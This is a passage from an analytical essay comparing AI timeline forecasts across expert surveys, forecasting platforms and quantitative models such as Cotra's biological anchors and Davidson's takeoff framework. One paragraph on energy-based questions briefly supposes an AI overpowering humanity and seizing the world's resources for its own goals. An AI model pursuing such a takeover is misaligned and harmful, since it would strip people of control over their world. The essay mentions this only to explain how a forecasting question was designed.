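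The preceding questions may also explain the gap between the FAOL and HLMI dates. Respondents in the FAOL group first dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named and dated an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just dated that occupation to 2120 would be inconsistent if they then dated full automation to 2050. The HLMI group wasn't asked these questions first. Among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, the average date for the last occupation, after trimming extreme answers, moved about 32 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and the average for FAOL moved about 38 years earlier. Both estimates are very imprecise (the first could be anywhere from 5 to 59 years), but they fit the idea that respondents based their FAOL date on the occupation they had just named. The existing data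 can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the preceding questions, but AI Impacts could easily test this by showing a random half of the group the FAOL question first.

Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Respondents to the FAOL question could allow for wars, pandemics or bans, which would push their dates back. But this seems unlikely to be the main reason that the combined forecast gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and FAOL only a 20% chance by 2051. Disruption alone could explain that gap only if respondents saw at least a 60% chance of a disruption severe enough to prevent full automation by mid-century (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2).

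In its January 2024 preprint, the team makes two more suggestions, based on its experience of testing the questions. Neither appears in the peer-reviewed version of October 2025. The first is that respondents thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Other answers in the survey count against this. When respondents named occupations likely to be among the last to be automated, they most often chose jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management (49) and the arts, media and sport (39). Some of these jobs are partly physical, but most respondents did not have builders and plumbers in mind. They also gave a 50% chance that a machine could install the wiring in a new house within 17 years, well before HLMI.

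The second suggestion is that respondents took FAOL to require adoption, despite the instruction. The phrase "full automation of labor" sounds like a change in the economy, and the questionnaire from AI Impacts (2022) makes the misreading easier. It defines FAOL in terms of machines that "could be built", but then asks how likely it is that full automation "will happen" within 10, 20 or 50 years. A careless reader could easily answer a question about the labour market instead. Even Sarma and colleagues at RAND describe FAOL as requiring deployment, which contradicts the definition.

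This last explanation matters most for comparing AGI with transformative AI. If it were correct, the HLMI date would be a forecast of capability, the FAOL date would be partly a forecast of impact, and the 70 years between them would be an estimate of how long the economy takes to catch up. But the surveys also include a more direct measure of what researchers expect after HLMI, and it suggests a much shorter delay. The median respondent gave a 20% chance of an explosive improvement in global technology within two years of HLMI and an 80% chance within 30 years. If the chance rises steadily in between, it reaches 50% after about 16 years. Such an improvement is closer to Karnofsky's idea of TAI than the automation of every job is, and it could happen decades before the last job is automated. So 2116 should not be used as a TAI date, even if some respondents did have adoption in mind.

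The warm-up questions and the adoption reading seem the most plausible of these explanations, and both could contribute, but neither has been properly tested. The surveys asked each person about either HLMI or FAOL, so they can't show whether someone who saw both questions together would date one long after the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoids that problem by asking the same people about both capability and impact.

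### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

The format of the question changes the forecast date even when the definition stays the same. In 2023, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in about 2040. Those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away, in about 2057. The survey team had randomly assigned respondents to the two groups, which had 875 and 837 people. The 2016 and 2022 surveys showed the same effect. The published date of 2047 gives the two formats equal weight because the team has no evidence about which is more accurate.

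The two formats should give consistent answers, since both collect points on the same probability curve. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years can answer "20 years" when asked how long until the chance reaches 50%, or "50%" when asked for the chance within 20 years. The disagreement suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and formed one on the spot, using cues in the question. For instance, the years listed may have suggested a sensible timescale, though the surveys don't test this.

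Adamczewski tabulates the raw answers from the 2023 survey, before any curve-fitting or averaging. They show how question format and milestone together affect the forecasts.

| Median raw answer, 2023 | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within the longest period offered | 50% (40 years) | 10% (50 years) |

Respondents expected FAOL much later than HLMI in both formats, so the team's statistics did not create the gap. The table also shows how much a survey designer's choices can change the result. One version of the survey would have supported the headline that AI researchers see even odds of machines outperforming people at everything within 20 years, and another that they see a 10% chance within 50 years.

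A framing effect this large makes any single date doubtful, but it affects comparisons over time less if the format stays the same. In 2023, even the format that gave later dates produced an estimate of 34 years, shorter than the 37 years from the two formats combined in 2022, so researchers' expectations had moved earlier. To keep its surveys comparable, the team also retained an error from the first one, which offered 40 years instead of the intended 50 as the longest period for HLMI.

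### Merging the two questions

Adamczewski's reanalysis, which AI Impacts published, treats high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) as two wordings of one question and merges the answers. He worried that separate results let people pick whichever suited them. Of 20 articles citing the 2023 survey, he found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date and omitted the FAOL date, which fell in the next century. One gave both, and none gave only FAOL.

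He pooled the answers to the two questions, resampling the smaller FAOL group so that both counted equally. The combined forecast gives a 20% chance that machines can do all tasks or occupations by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103.

| 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
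| Merged, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The merged forecast reaches 80% earlier than either of the others. Pooling alone could not do this, but Adamczewski also took the median of respondents' probabilities in each year, whereas the original team took the mean. Suppose that, for some early year, seven respondents out of ten give a 2% chance and three give 90%. The mean is about 28% and the median is 2%. If, for a later year, seven out of a different ten give 95% and three give 1%, the mean is about 67% and the median is 95%. The median starts lower and finishes higher, so its curve is steeper.

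The difference is greatest for FAOL because opinion on it is so polarised. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents with probabilities near zero and another with probabilities near one. The HLMI answers vary widely but do not split into two camps. The 2843 date comes from the most sceptical FAOL answers. If a large enough minority thinks full automation is almost impossible, the mean can't reach 80%, however certain everyone else is. We would expect such a split if some people were answering about feasibility and others about adoption, but a sincere disagreement about feasibility would look the same.

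Averaging the raw answers in years would be worse. For the 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL), their mean is about 784,000 years. The team recorded "never" as 100 million years, so a handful of such answers are enough to make the mean that large.

The type of curve fitted to each person's answers has very little effect on the combined forecast. A gamma distribution has only two parameters, so it often can't pass through all three of a respondent's points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve implied 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that match every answer exactly, and the combined forecast hardly changed.

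He has moderate confidence that merging the questions is an improvement and very low confidence that the median is better than the mean, even though the choice between median and mean has a large effect on the numbers. The case for merging depends on the two questions being about the same event. If they are, the merged date of 2073 averages out some of the noise from wording. If respondents were thinking of two different events, 2073 is not a forecast of either one. Since nobody knows which is true, the separate results are more useful for seeing how the choice of target changes the date.

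Adamczewski would rather people quote a range than a median. In his merged analysis, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. The researchers seem only partly aware of how far apart they are. In the 2023 survey, 44% of those asked said they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher on the timing of HLMI, and only 10% said "a lot".

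### Asking about shares of paid work

In a 2018 survey, published in 2019, Gruetzemacher and colleagues defined TAI by the share of work in which AI replaces humans, rather than by an all-or-nothing threshold. This definition concerns AI's impact, but they asked only about what AI could feasibly do. The survey therefore gives dates for a capability that might lead to TAI, and readers have to add the time needed for adoption to estimate when the transformation itself would occur.

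The survey's designers asked about several shares of work because they thought the concept was too ambiguous for one question. The earlier comparisons between thresholds, and between narrow systems and a single broad one, use the dates given a 50% probability. The other columns show how uncertain the typical respondent was about each date.

| Share of paid tasks | Systems | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
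|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Any collection | 2023 | 2028 | 2047 |
| 90% | Any collection | 2028 | 2043 | 2068 |
| 90% | One broad system | 2033 | 2051 | 2078 |
| 99% | Any collection | 2043 | 2068 | 2117 |
| 99% | One broad system | 2048 | 2068 | 2118 |

(These are median answers, converted from years after 2018 and rounded.)

The gap between the 10% date and the 90% date widens from 24 years for half of paid tasks to about 70 years for 99% of them. Five people indicated that AI would never be able to do half of paid tasks, and 15 indicated that it would never be able to do 99%.

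These dates have weaknesses too. Of the 164 people who completed the survey, 45 came from a conference on human-level AI, which probably attracted enthusiasts, and they gave significantly earlier dates with less uncertainty. The respondents also seem to have judged AI's abilities generously, since their median answer was that AI could already do 21.5% of paid tasks in 2018. They estimated that this share would reach 40% in five years and 60% in ten, which is slightly inconsistent with the table. Someone whose best guess is 60% of tasks by 2028 should think it more likely than not that AI will have passed 50% by then, but the median respondent gave that only even odds.

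The survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues is a useful check on the AI Impacts puzzle because it asked about paid work but used the word "tasks". It told respondents that jobs are collections of tasks, and that AI might do half of what a lawyer does without replacing the lawyer. Respondents' date for 99% of paid tasks, 2068, is close to the HLMI dates from the AI Impacts surveys before and after it (2061 and 2060) and at least 70 years earlier than the FAOL dates (2138 and 2164). The comparison is loose, since the standard was a typical human, with no condition on cost, and AI did not have to do the hardest 1% of tasks. But it suggests that mentioning employment is not enough to push researchers' forecasts into the next century. Their forecasts seem to move that late when they have to imagine a machine taking over a whole job.

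## Forecasting platforms and their resolution criteria

Forecasting platforms have to define their questions more strictly than the AI Impacts surveys, which could leave some of the meaning of "full automation" to each respondent because nobody was going to score the answers. On Metaculus, people spread their probability over possible dates and earn points for accuracy, so someone must eventually declare that the event has happened. Manifold, where people bet play money, and Kalshi and Polymarket, where they bet real money, must also pay the winners. These platforms therefore replace a concept such as AGI with resolution criteria, and the dates they publish are forecasts of when those criteria will be met.

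### From a concept to a set of tests

Forecasting platforms differ in how much they leave to a judge's discretion. *Long list of AI questions* contrasts Metaculus, where questions are meant to be explicit and rigorous, with Manifold, which allows almost any question. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?*, which stood at 15% in May 2026, describes AGI as a system that can reason and learn its way through almost any kind of problem about as flexibly as a person. This is close to what many people mean by AGI, but two honest judges could easily disagree about whether a particular system fits the description.

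Metaculus uses concrete tests to resolve its AGI questions. Anthony (2020) posted the easier of its two main questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, in January 2020. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, explains that AGI is hard to define precisely and that it aimed to tie the term to established benchmarks, even if that set a somewhat lower bar. The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), followed in August.

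| Kind of test | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes text, images and audio |
| Language and knowledge | Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | Average at least 90% across a large set of questions from many academic and professional fields |
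| Mathematics and coding | Reach the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section, working from images of the pages | Solve at least 90% of interview-level problems in the APPS coding benchmark at the first attempt |
| Acting in an environment | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or an equivalent, from human-readable instructions |
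| Integration | One unified system does all of this | One unified system does all of this |

In a Turing test, judges converse with a hidden partner and try to tell whether it is human. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader can interpret only with common sense. The requirement for a unified system is meant to exclude a bundle of separate programs, each built for one test. For instance, the system should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress while it plays the game.

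These tests leave out much of the original concept. A person who can do school mathematics, hold a conversation and master a new game can probably learn an office job, but that inference is much weaker for a machine. Neither set of criteria includes working for a week without supervision or doing the work at a competitive price. The Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* resolves according to whether its creator feels comfortable using the term AGI for the first system to meet the harder criteria. Traders gave a 76% chance that the criteria will prove too weak, but only seven had taken part.

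### Criteria that have aged

By February 2026, AI models had arguably met most of the easier criteria. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relays a post by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. He credited GPT-4.5 with passing a Turing test equivalent to the Loebner Prize, GPT-3 with passing the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with passing the SAT, which left only the Atari game. Crediting GPT-3 seems generous, since it scored well below 90% on Winogrande, the harder version that Metaculus gives as an example. Metaculus also requires a single system to meet the criteria, and these were three different models. A more recent model could probably pass all three tests, but someone would have to demonstrate it.

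The Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest, last ran in 2019 and no longer accepts entries. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) opened in September 2021 and resolved about a month later, although forecasting was due to stay open until 2025. The Loebner criterion is still usable because it accepts any test "of the type" that would have won, but somebody must decide what counts as equivalent. The SAT criterion originally allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, which almost no outsider could check for a model trained on much of the internet. Metaculus later dropped that limit.

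The harder question also relies on ageing benchmarks. Leading models passed 90% on the knowledge questions in 2024, according to their developers. For coding, developers have largely moved from the APPS benchmark to newer tests. A 2022 Metaculus question on the best score on APPS's introductory problems was due to resolve at the end of 2025 but was still unresolved in June 2026. Metaculus may have the same trouble settling a question about the interview-level problems. The models' coding ability is unlikely to be the obstacle. In March 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level* (2021), which concerns harder problems solved at the first attempt, was 2027.

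The remaining requirements are the long Turing test conversation and the model car task. Metaculus will accept a single demonstration of each, as long as its administrators think the Turing test was well designed. The question was still open in October 2026, so no system had been judged to meet all the requirements.

Under its original rules, the easier question can resolve without formal tests if a developer states confidently and credibly that its system meets the criteria. In a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. A company could therefore settle the question fairly easily, but it has little commercial reason to care about an Atari game from the 1980s.

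### How the dates have moved

Sarma and colleagues report that the median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Dated copies of the two questions show less steady movement since the start of 2025.

| Copy | Weakly general AI, median | First general AI system, median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 22 February 2025 | 21 October 2027 | 31 July 2032 |
| Metaculus, 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | |
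| Metaculus, 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | |
| Metaculus, 20 October 2025 | 9 May 2027 | October 2033 |
| Anthony, 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, 15 March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| Metaculus, 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |
| Metaculus, 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

About 1,800 people had forecast the easier question by October 2026, and about 1,900 the harder one.

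Between August 2025 and July 2026, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI moved 16 months later, while AI models improved quickly. The passage of time alone could have produced this shift, without any loss of confidence. In August 2025, forecasters gave a 25% chance by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. Suppose someone held those beliefs and by late July 2026 had learned only that no system had qualified. If the probability is spread evenly between the quartiles, about 36% of it was on dates that had passed by then, and the median of the rest is in mid-2029. Putting more of the probability early in each interval could move that median to late 2028, which is still no earlier than the one Metaculus showed. Forecasters may even have become slightly more optimistic while their median date moved later.

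This calculation assumes that forecasters rule out dates once they have passed, but under the resolution rules a past date can still be correct. The easier question, on weakly general AI, resolves to the date on which a system's abilities were first publicly described, even if the judges accept the system much later. On 26 October 2026, the lower quartile of forecasts for this question was 23 September 2026, more than a month earlier. Forecasters were therefore giving roughly a 25% chance that a qualifying system was already public, unless many had left old forecasts in place.

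### Whether forecasts follow the wording

These dates may have moved slowly because forecasters think about the particular tests and pay little attention to AI's general ability. Some of their comments support this explanation, since they discuss specific criteria and not whether AI can do useful work. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of the game and the requirement for a unified system. When that market opened, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was 18 October 2025. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the conversation is the hardest criterion because it is the only one in which people are trying to make the machine fail.

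But forecasters who considered the same details could still disagree about which test mattered, and the game can't account for the whole delay. In November 2025 the median on Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) was 29 April 2026 for learning it in under 30 minutes. At about the same time, the median for weakly general AI was October 2027, even though that question's limit is 100 hours. Only 62 people had forecast the 30-minute question, and learning to play may require less than exploring all 24 rooms. An older question also suggests that forecasters did not see the game as a distant goal. When Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma’s Revenge?* (2017) closed in August 2018, its 90 forecasters expected success by June 2019.

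Other evidence suggests that people often forecast AI progress in general rather than the specific event a question defines. Metaculus lets users vote on factors that might change a date. For the harder question in March 2026, the factors with the most votes on the Longterm Wiki copy were a war over Taiwan (84) and strong American regulation of AI companies (52). Both would affect nearly any AI milestone. The labels are muddled, with both factors marked as making AGI come earlier, so the votes are better evidence of which factors people considered than of how they expected those factors to change the date. A commenter on Manifold's *AGI When?* noticed that Manifold and Metaculus both gave 2030 for AGI despite using different definitions, which would be a surprising coincidence if everyone were reading the criteria closely.

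The change in autumn 2026 is the strongest evidence against the wording explanation. Between July and October, the median for weakly general AI moved almost a year earlier, and the median for the general system about two years earlier. Apart from some form of conversation, the two questions share no test, so the most likely cause is a change of view about AI as a whole. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts that October. He found that superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it. Anyone who came to share that view would have reason to bring both dates forward, whatever they thought about the individual tests.

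The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap between the two dates, while changes in opinion about AI in general explain many of their movements. Short-term changes warrant caution. Over ten days in October 2025, the date for weakly general AI moved five months later, while the date for the general system moved four months earlier.

Platforms can use the same criteria and still report numbers that aren't directly comparable. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the Metaculus criteria, but in April 2026 it showed an expected year of 2036, about four years after the Metaculus median from March. Part of that gap may exist because Manifold showed an average, which late dates on its scale to 2100 can pull above the median.

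### Questions about growth and energy

Far fewer people on these platforms have forecast AI's economic effects. One question, from the researcher Matthew Barnett, is aimed directly at transformative AI. According to *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, forecasters predict the first year in which world energy consumption exceeds 130% of every prior year's. Published statistics are enough to resolve the question, without a definition of intelligence. Because the comparison is with every earlier year, a rebound from a war or a depression wouldn't count unless it also beat the old record by more than 30%.

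Barnett used energy consumption instead of economic output because, if AI overpowered humanity and seized the world's resources for its own goals, GDP might collapse while machines consumed more energy than ever. This partly answers Kokotajlo's objection that a takeover could come before growth accelerates, but the question's date would still fall after the takeover. The question would also miss some transformations entirely. For example, Karnofsky's world changed by machine surveillance might need little extra energy.

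Metaculus also has a family of questions about the world five years after AGI. In October 2026 the median forecast for average annual growth in world GDP was 7.41%, with the middle half of the probability between 3.38% and 11.6%. At that rate the world economy would double in about ten years, compared with about 23 years at a more familiar 3%. This growth would be extraordinary by modern standards, but far below the 20% to 30% that economists call explosive growth.

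The same platform's employment forecast suggests a much bigger upheaval than its growth forecast. The median forecast was that 39.7% of Americans would be working five years after AGI, down from roughly 60% today. Employment would fall by about a third, so the same future could count as transformative under a definition based on jobs but fall well short of one based on explosive growth. Only 35 people forecast growth and 28 forecast employment, compared with about 1,900 who forecast the date of the general AI system.

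The growth forecast is also conditional on AGI arriving, so it doesn't date transformative AI. If the five years are counted from the median date for the general AI system, November 2030, the forecast implies growth of about 7% in late 2035. On those figures, human-level AI would come at least five years before explosive growth, and quite possibly much longer. But forecasters won't receive points until five years after AGI arrives, so they have little incentive to keep their forecasts up to date.

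### Betting on an announcement

Some markets avoid defining AGI by paying out when a company says it has built it. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a contract available through a cryptocurrency wallet, requires an official announcement that a company has achieved or developed AGI. Claims of an "AGI-like" or "near-AGI" system don't count. A "Yes" share typically pays a dollar if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 64 cents implies a probability of about 64%. In June 2026, prices implied a 64% chance of such an announcement before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031.

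The contract is easy to judge because it depends on what a company says, but for the same reason it is a poor guide to capability. A company could announce AGI to attract investors, or avoid the word because it would alarm regulators, so traders have to consider its incentives. One trader on Manifold's *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?* pointed out that the market would resolve YES on a claim alone, even if many people wouldn't call the system AGI. Another cited reports that OpenAI had to reach $100 billion in profits before it could declare AGI, and so expected no announcement for years.

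The June 2026 prices look odd as a forecast of technology. They imply that if no company announces AGI before 2029, the chance of an announcement in the following two years is only 25% (9 points out of the remaining 36). A forecaster who thought AI was steadily approaching human ability would normally expect a higher chance. Traders may think that companies will announce AGI during a particular period of competition or not at all. The long contracts may also be somewhat underpriced, since buying them ties up money for years.

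Markets on a single company give lower probabilities. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, which resolves on OpenAI's own announcement, stood in April 2026 at 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. The 2025 version, recorded in Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*, attracted about 1,000 traders and $358,000 in trading, with late trades pricing "No" at 99.9 cents. Company insiders could also know the outcome in advance, and Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI* (The Information) that companies are scrambling to stop employees from betting with confidential information. Insider trading would make the price a better predictor of the announcement, but not of what the AI system can do.

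### Whether resolvable questions make AGI look closer

Sarma and colleagues argue that platforms probably give earlier dates than surveys because a resolvable question is narrower than the broad concept and therefore easier to satisfy. The available dates are consistent with this. The AI Impacts survey of December 2024 gave 2042 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), while the Metaculus median for a general AI system two months later was July 2032. However, different people answered, and neither source can be used to separate the effect of the criteria from the effect of who was asked.

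The argument is sound when a platform's tests are a small sample of the tasks the broader target requires. A machine that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also play an Atari game and assemble a model Ferrari, so the ability to pass the Metaculus tests can't arrive later than HLMI. The argument fails for definitions of AGI that leave out physical work. A system that matched top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would count as AGI for the AI Futures Project, even if it lacked the robotic skill to assemble the model. For that definition, the Metaculus criteria could give too late a date.

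Obsolete tests add another kind of delay, because a platform records a demonstration or a credible claim, and either may come long after the ability. If a system able to meet every criterion for weakly general AI appeared in 2027 but nobody tried it on *Montezuma's Revenge* until 2030, the question could resolve three years late. A system must meet all the criteria together, so one neglected benchmark can delay resolution. When the general AI system is compared with HLMI, the bias that Sarma and colleagues describe is probably larger than this delay, because passing a handful of tests requires much less than performing every human task. For weakly general AI, the delay in testing may now matter more, because most of the tests are within reach or already passed.

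Metaculus could replace the old tests with current ones, but forecasters would then be predicting a different event under the same title. Even dropping the limit on SAT training data made the target slightly easier, so part of any later shift in the median could reflect the edit. Leaving the criteria unchanged keeps forecasts comparable over time, but they then depend partly on when someone chooses to test an AI system on an old video game.

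## Models that compute a date from a threshold

A forecaster who builds a quantitative model doesn't need a judge to decide when the target has arrived, but does need to turn the target into a number. The number might be the amount of computation it takes to train a sufficiently capable system, or how much faster programmers work with AI than without it. The model then extends a trend until it reaches that number. If the relevant quantity doubles at a steady rate, the calculation is short:

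years until the target = doubling time in years × log₂(amount required ÷ amount today)

In this calculation, the choice of target only sets the threshold that a growing quantity must reach. Under steady exponential growth, the date depends on the logarithm of that threshold, so if the quantity doubles every year, a threshold a thousand times higher takes only about ten more years to reach. Three influential models are more complicated versions of this calculation. When AI speeds up its own development and the trend accelerates, the dates for different targets move closer together.

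### Cotra's biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report Cotra wrote at Open Philanthropy in 2020, estimated when a developer could afford to train a transformative AI system. Cotra took Open Philanthropy's definition of TAI to mean roughly a tenfold acceleration in economic growth, to 20% or 30% a year. Because a growth rate can't be converted directly into an amount of computation, she replaced it with a single program that would cause the acceleration if people used it wherever it was profitable. Her main example was a program that could do almost anything an educated professional can do remotely from a computer, far faster and at no greater cost.

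This turned an impact target into a capability target, and the rest of the model concerns only the program. Cotra estimated how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) it would take to train the program with the algorithms of 2020. Her central estimate for the human brain was the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and she assumed that the program would need about ten times as much. In her main scenarios, the total for training is a product of three terms:

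training computation = FLOP per second of experience × seconds of experience per lesson × number of lessons

The seconds per lesson measure how long the program must act before it gets feedback on whether it did well. A program that predicts the next word of a text gets feedback almost at once, while one that runs research projects might wait months. The choice of target affects the estimate most through this number, because the tasks a program must learn determine how long feedback takes. Cotra was unsure how long the wait would be, or whether this was the right way to estimate the total, so she divided her probability among several hypotheses.

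| Basis for the estimate of training computation | Weight |
|---|---|
| What one human brain performs from birth to adulthood | 5% |
| Brain-sized neural network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Brain-sized neural network, feedback within hours or days | 30% |
| Brain-sized neural network, feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
| Neural network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
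| What all animal brains performed over the course of evolution | 10% |
| None of these, because all of them are too low | 10% |

Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that the framework treats computation as a key bottleneck to AI progress, so a measurable quantity can be used to forecast when TAI will arrive. Cotra projected how much computation developers could buy. She assumed that its price would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She also assumed that the largest training budget would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The probability of TAI by a given year is the weighted share of her estimates of the required computation that the best-funded developer could afford by then. This probability first reaches 50% in about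 2052.

Cotra's assumptions also let us calculate how far a different target would move the date. Her three trends add up to about 1.3 doublings a year (1/2 + 1/2.5 + 1/2.5), so a tenfold increase in the computation required would delay the date by about 2.6 years. After budgets reach their ceiling, around 2040, the delay would be about four years. Suppose one target needs only feedback within minutes, while another needs feedback over days and therefore a thousand times as much computation. The harder target would arrive roughly 8 to 12 years later.

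There is a 50% chance that a developer could afford to train the program by 2052. A developer would still have to spend the money and train it successfully, and businesses would have to adopt it widely, before economic growth could reach 20% or 30%. Readers who quote 2052 as the date of an economic transformation leave out these steps.

Karnofsky, in *The "Biological Anchors" Method in a Nutshell* (2021), called Cotra's forecast the most informative he had found for transformative AI, with some caveats. But he was mainly concerned with a different target, AI that could automate essentially all the human work needed to advance science and technology. A program that can do any remote professional's job could presumably do most of that work, so Cotra's dates are a reasonable guide to his target. They would be too late, though, if scientific work turned out to be easier to automate than other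 remote professional work.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median about a decade earlier, to around 2040, a revision that AI Prophecy Index's *Thinker Profile* also records. She moved it partly because of new evidence, such as the continued success of larger models and hardware that was cheaper than she had assumed, and partly because she was now forecasting a less demanding event. In 2020 she had pictured a program able to do almost everything a remote worker can. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most AI research and engineering, because the resulting systems could soon automate everything else.

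Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected to the whole approach in 2021, arguing that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount a brain uses is almost no guide to how much an AI system would need. Karnofsky replied that the model was still useful as a loose upper limit, since researchers would probably find something more efficient than the methods it assumes. If Karnofsky was right, 2052 was not a central estimate for either target, even given what was known in 2020. The brain comparison is also better suited to forecasting human-level ability than tenfold growth. The claim that the program would cause such growth comes from a separate economic argument, which estimates of training requirements can't test.

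### Davidson's interval between partial and full automation

The trends in Cotra's model continue at a fixed pace, however capable AI becomes. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) let progress in AI change the trends. His central quantity is effective compute, the amount of computation used in training multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. More effective compute produces AI that can automate more tasks. This attracts investment, which pays for more computation, and speeds up research on hardware and algorithms (slides for his talk *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*). Each of these effects raises effective compute further.

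The model's interval starts when AI could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could readily perform all of them. Davidson's post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* defines AGI as this second threshold, with the added condition that AI performs the tasks as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably hand over the work after spending less than a year adapting their systems and workflows. Both thresholds are capability targets because AI can reach them before organisations hand over the work.

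Davidson's central estimate is that AI will take about three years to go from doing 20% of cognitive tasks to doing all of them, and will be significantly superhuman within another year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. His best guess was that doing all cognitive tasks takes roughly ten thousand times as much effective compute as doing the first 20%. At the pace in Cotra's model, that increase would take more than ten years (four orders of magnitude at 2.6 years each). Davidson's estimate is shorter because of investment and automated research.

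The same model therefore gives different dates for two targets. For example, if AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks in 2030, the model's central estimate would put AGI in about 2033. Karnofsky's condition for TAI, that AI could do more than half the world's paid work, would be met within those three years if cognitive work made up enough of the total. The model would then put TAI less than three years before AGI. Respondents to Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey expected a gap of 40 years between AI being able to do half of paid tasks and 99% of them. The survey question also covered physical work, which could explain part of the difference, but much of it probably comes from whether people expect early automation to speed up further automation.

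It is hard to tell when Davidson's interval starts. One reader looked for an existing measure and had to ask other forum users whether a public tracker shows when AI reached different shares of cognitive tasks. In 2018, respondents to a survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues already thought AI could do about a fifth of paid tasks. If the interval had started then, AI should have been able to do all cognitive work by about 2021. The survey doesn't refute Davidson's model, because his conditions on profit and adaptation are much stricter than the survey's wording. But it shows that informed people could disagree by many years about when AI crosses the first threshold.

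The distance between Davidson's thresholds is also largely a guess, because nobody has trained a system that can do everything. He therefore ran the model with a wide range of values, and argued that the interval would last more than ten years only if full automation proved very hard. Someone who thinks the last tasks are different in kind, perhaps because they require years of experience on the job, can accept every equation in the model and still expect a long interval.

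Two years earlier, Davidson had produced a forecast of AGI that used no estimate of computing requirements. He treated each year since the field's founding in 1956 as an attempt that had failed, and began with a 1 in 300 chance of success on the first attempt. Under the rule he used, this chance falls a little with every failure. After 64 failures by 2020, the chance of success within the next 16 years is

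16 ÷ (300 + 64 + 16 − 1) ≈ 4%

He raised this to a central estimate of about 8% by 2036, largely by considering versions that count researchers' work or computation instead of calendar years. The method accounts for the difficulty of AGI only through the choice of 1 in 300, which he based on how often other ambitious research efforts succeed. So a forecaster could use the same arithmetic whether human-level AI means doing 90% of tasks or 100%, but would have no principled way to give the two targets different dates. The later model needs far more assumptions, but it can distinguish between them.

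### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project forecasts a sequence of milestones, and its definitions have stayed mostly stable while its dates have moved a great deal.

| Milestone | Reached when |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | The leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | An AI company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on a team of the best human researchers without AI |
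| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

In the project's charts, "AGI" means top-expert-dominating AI. All four milestones are capability targets, but an automated researcher could still count as TAI under the threshold Cotra adopted in 2022, so on her view TAI would arrive one milestone before AGI.

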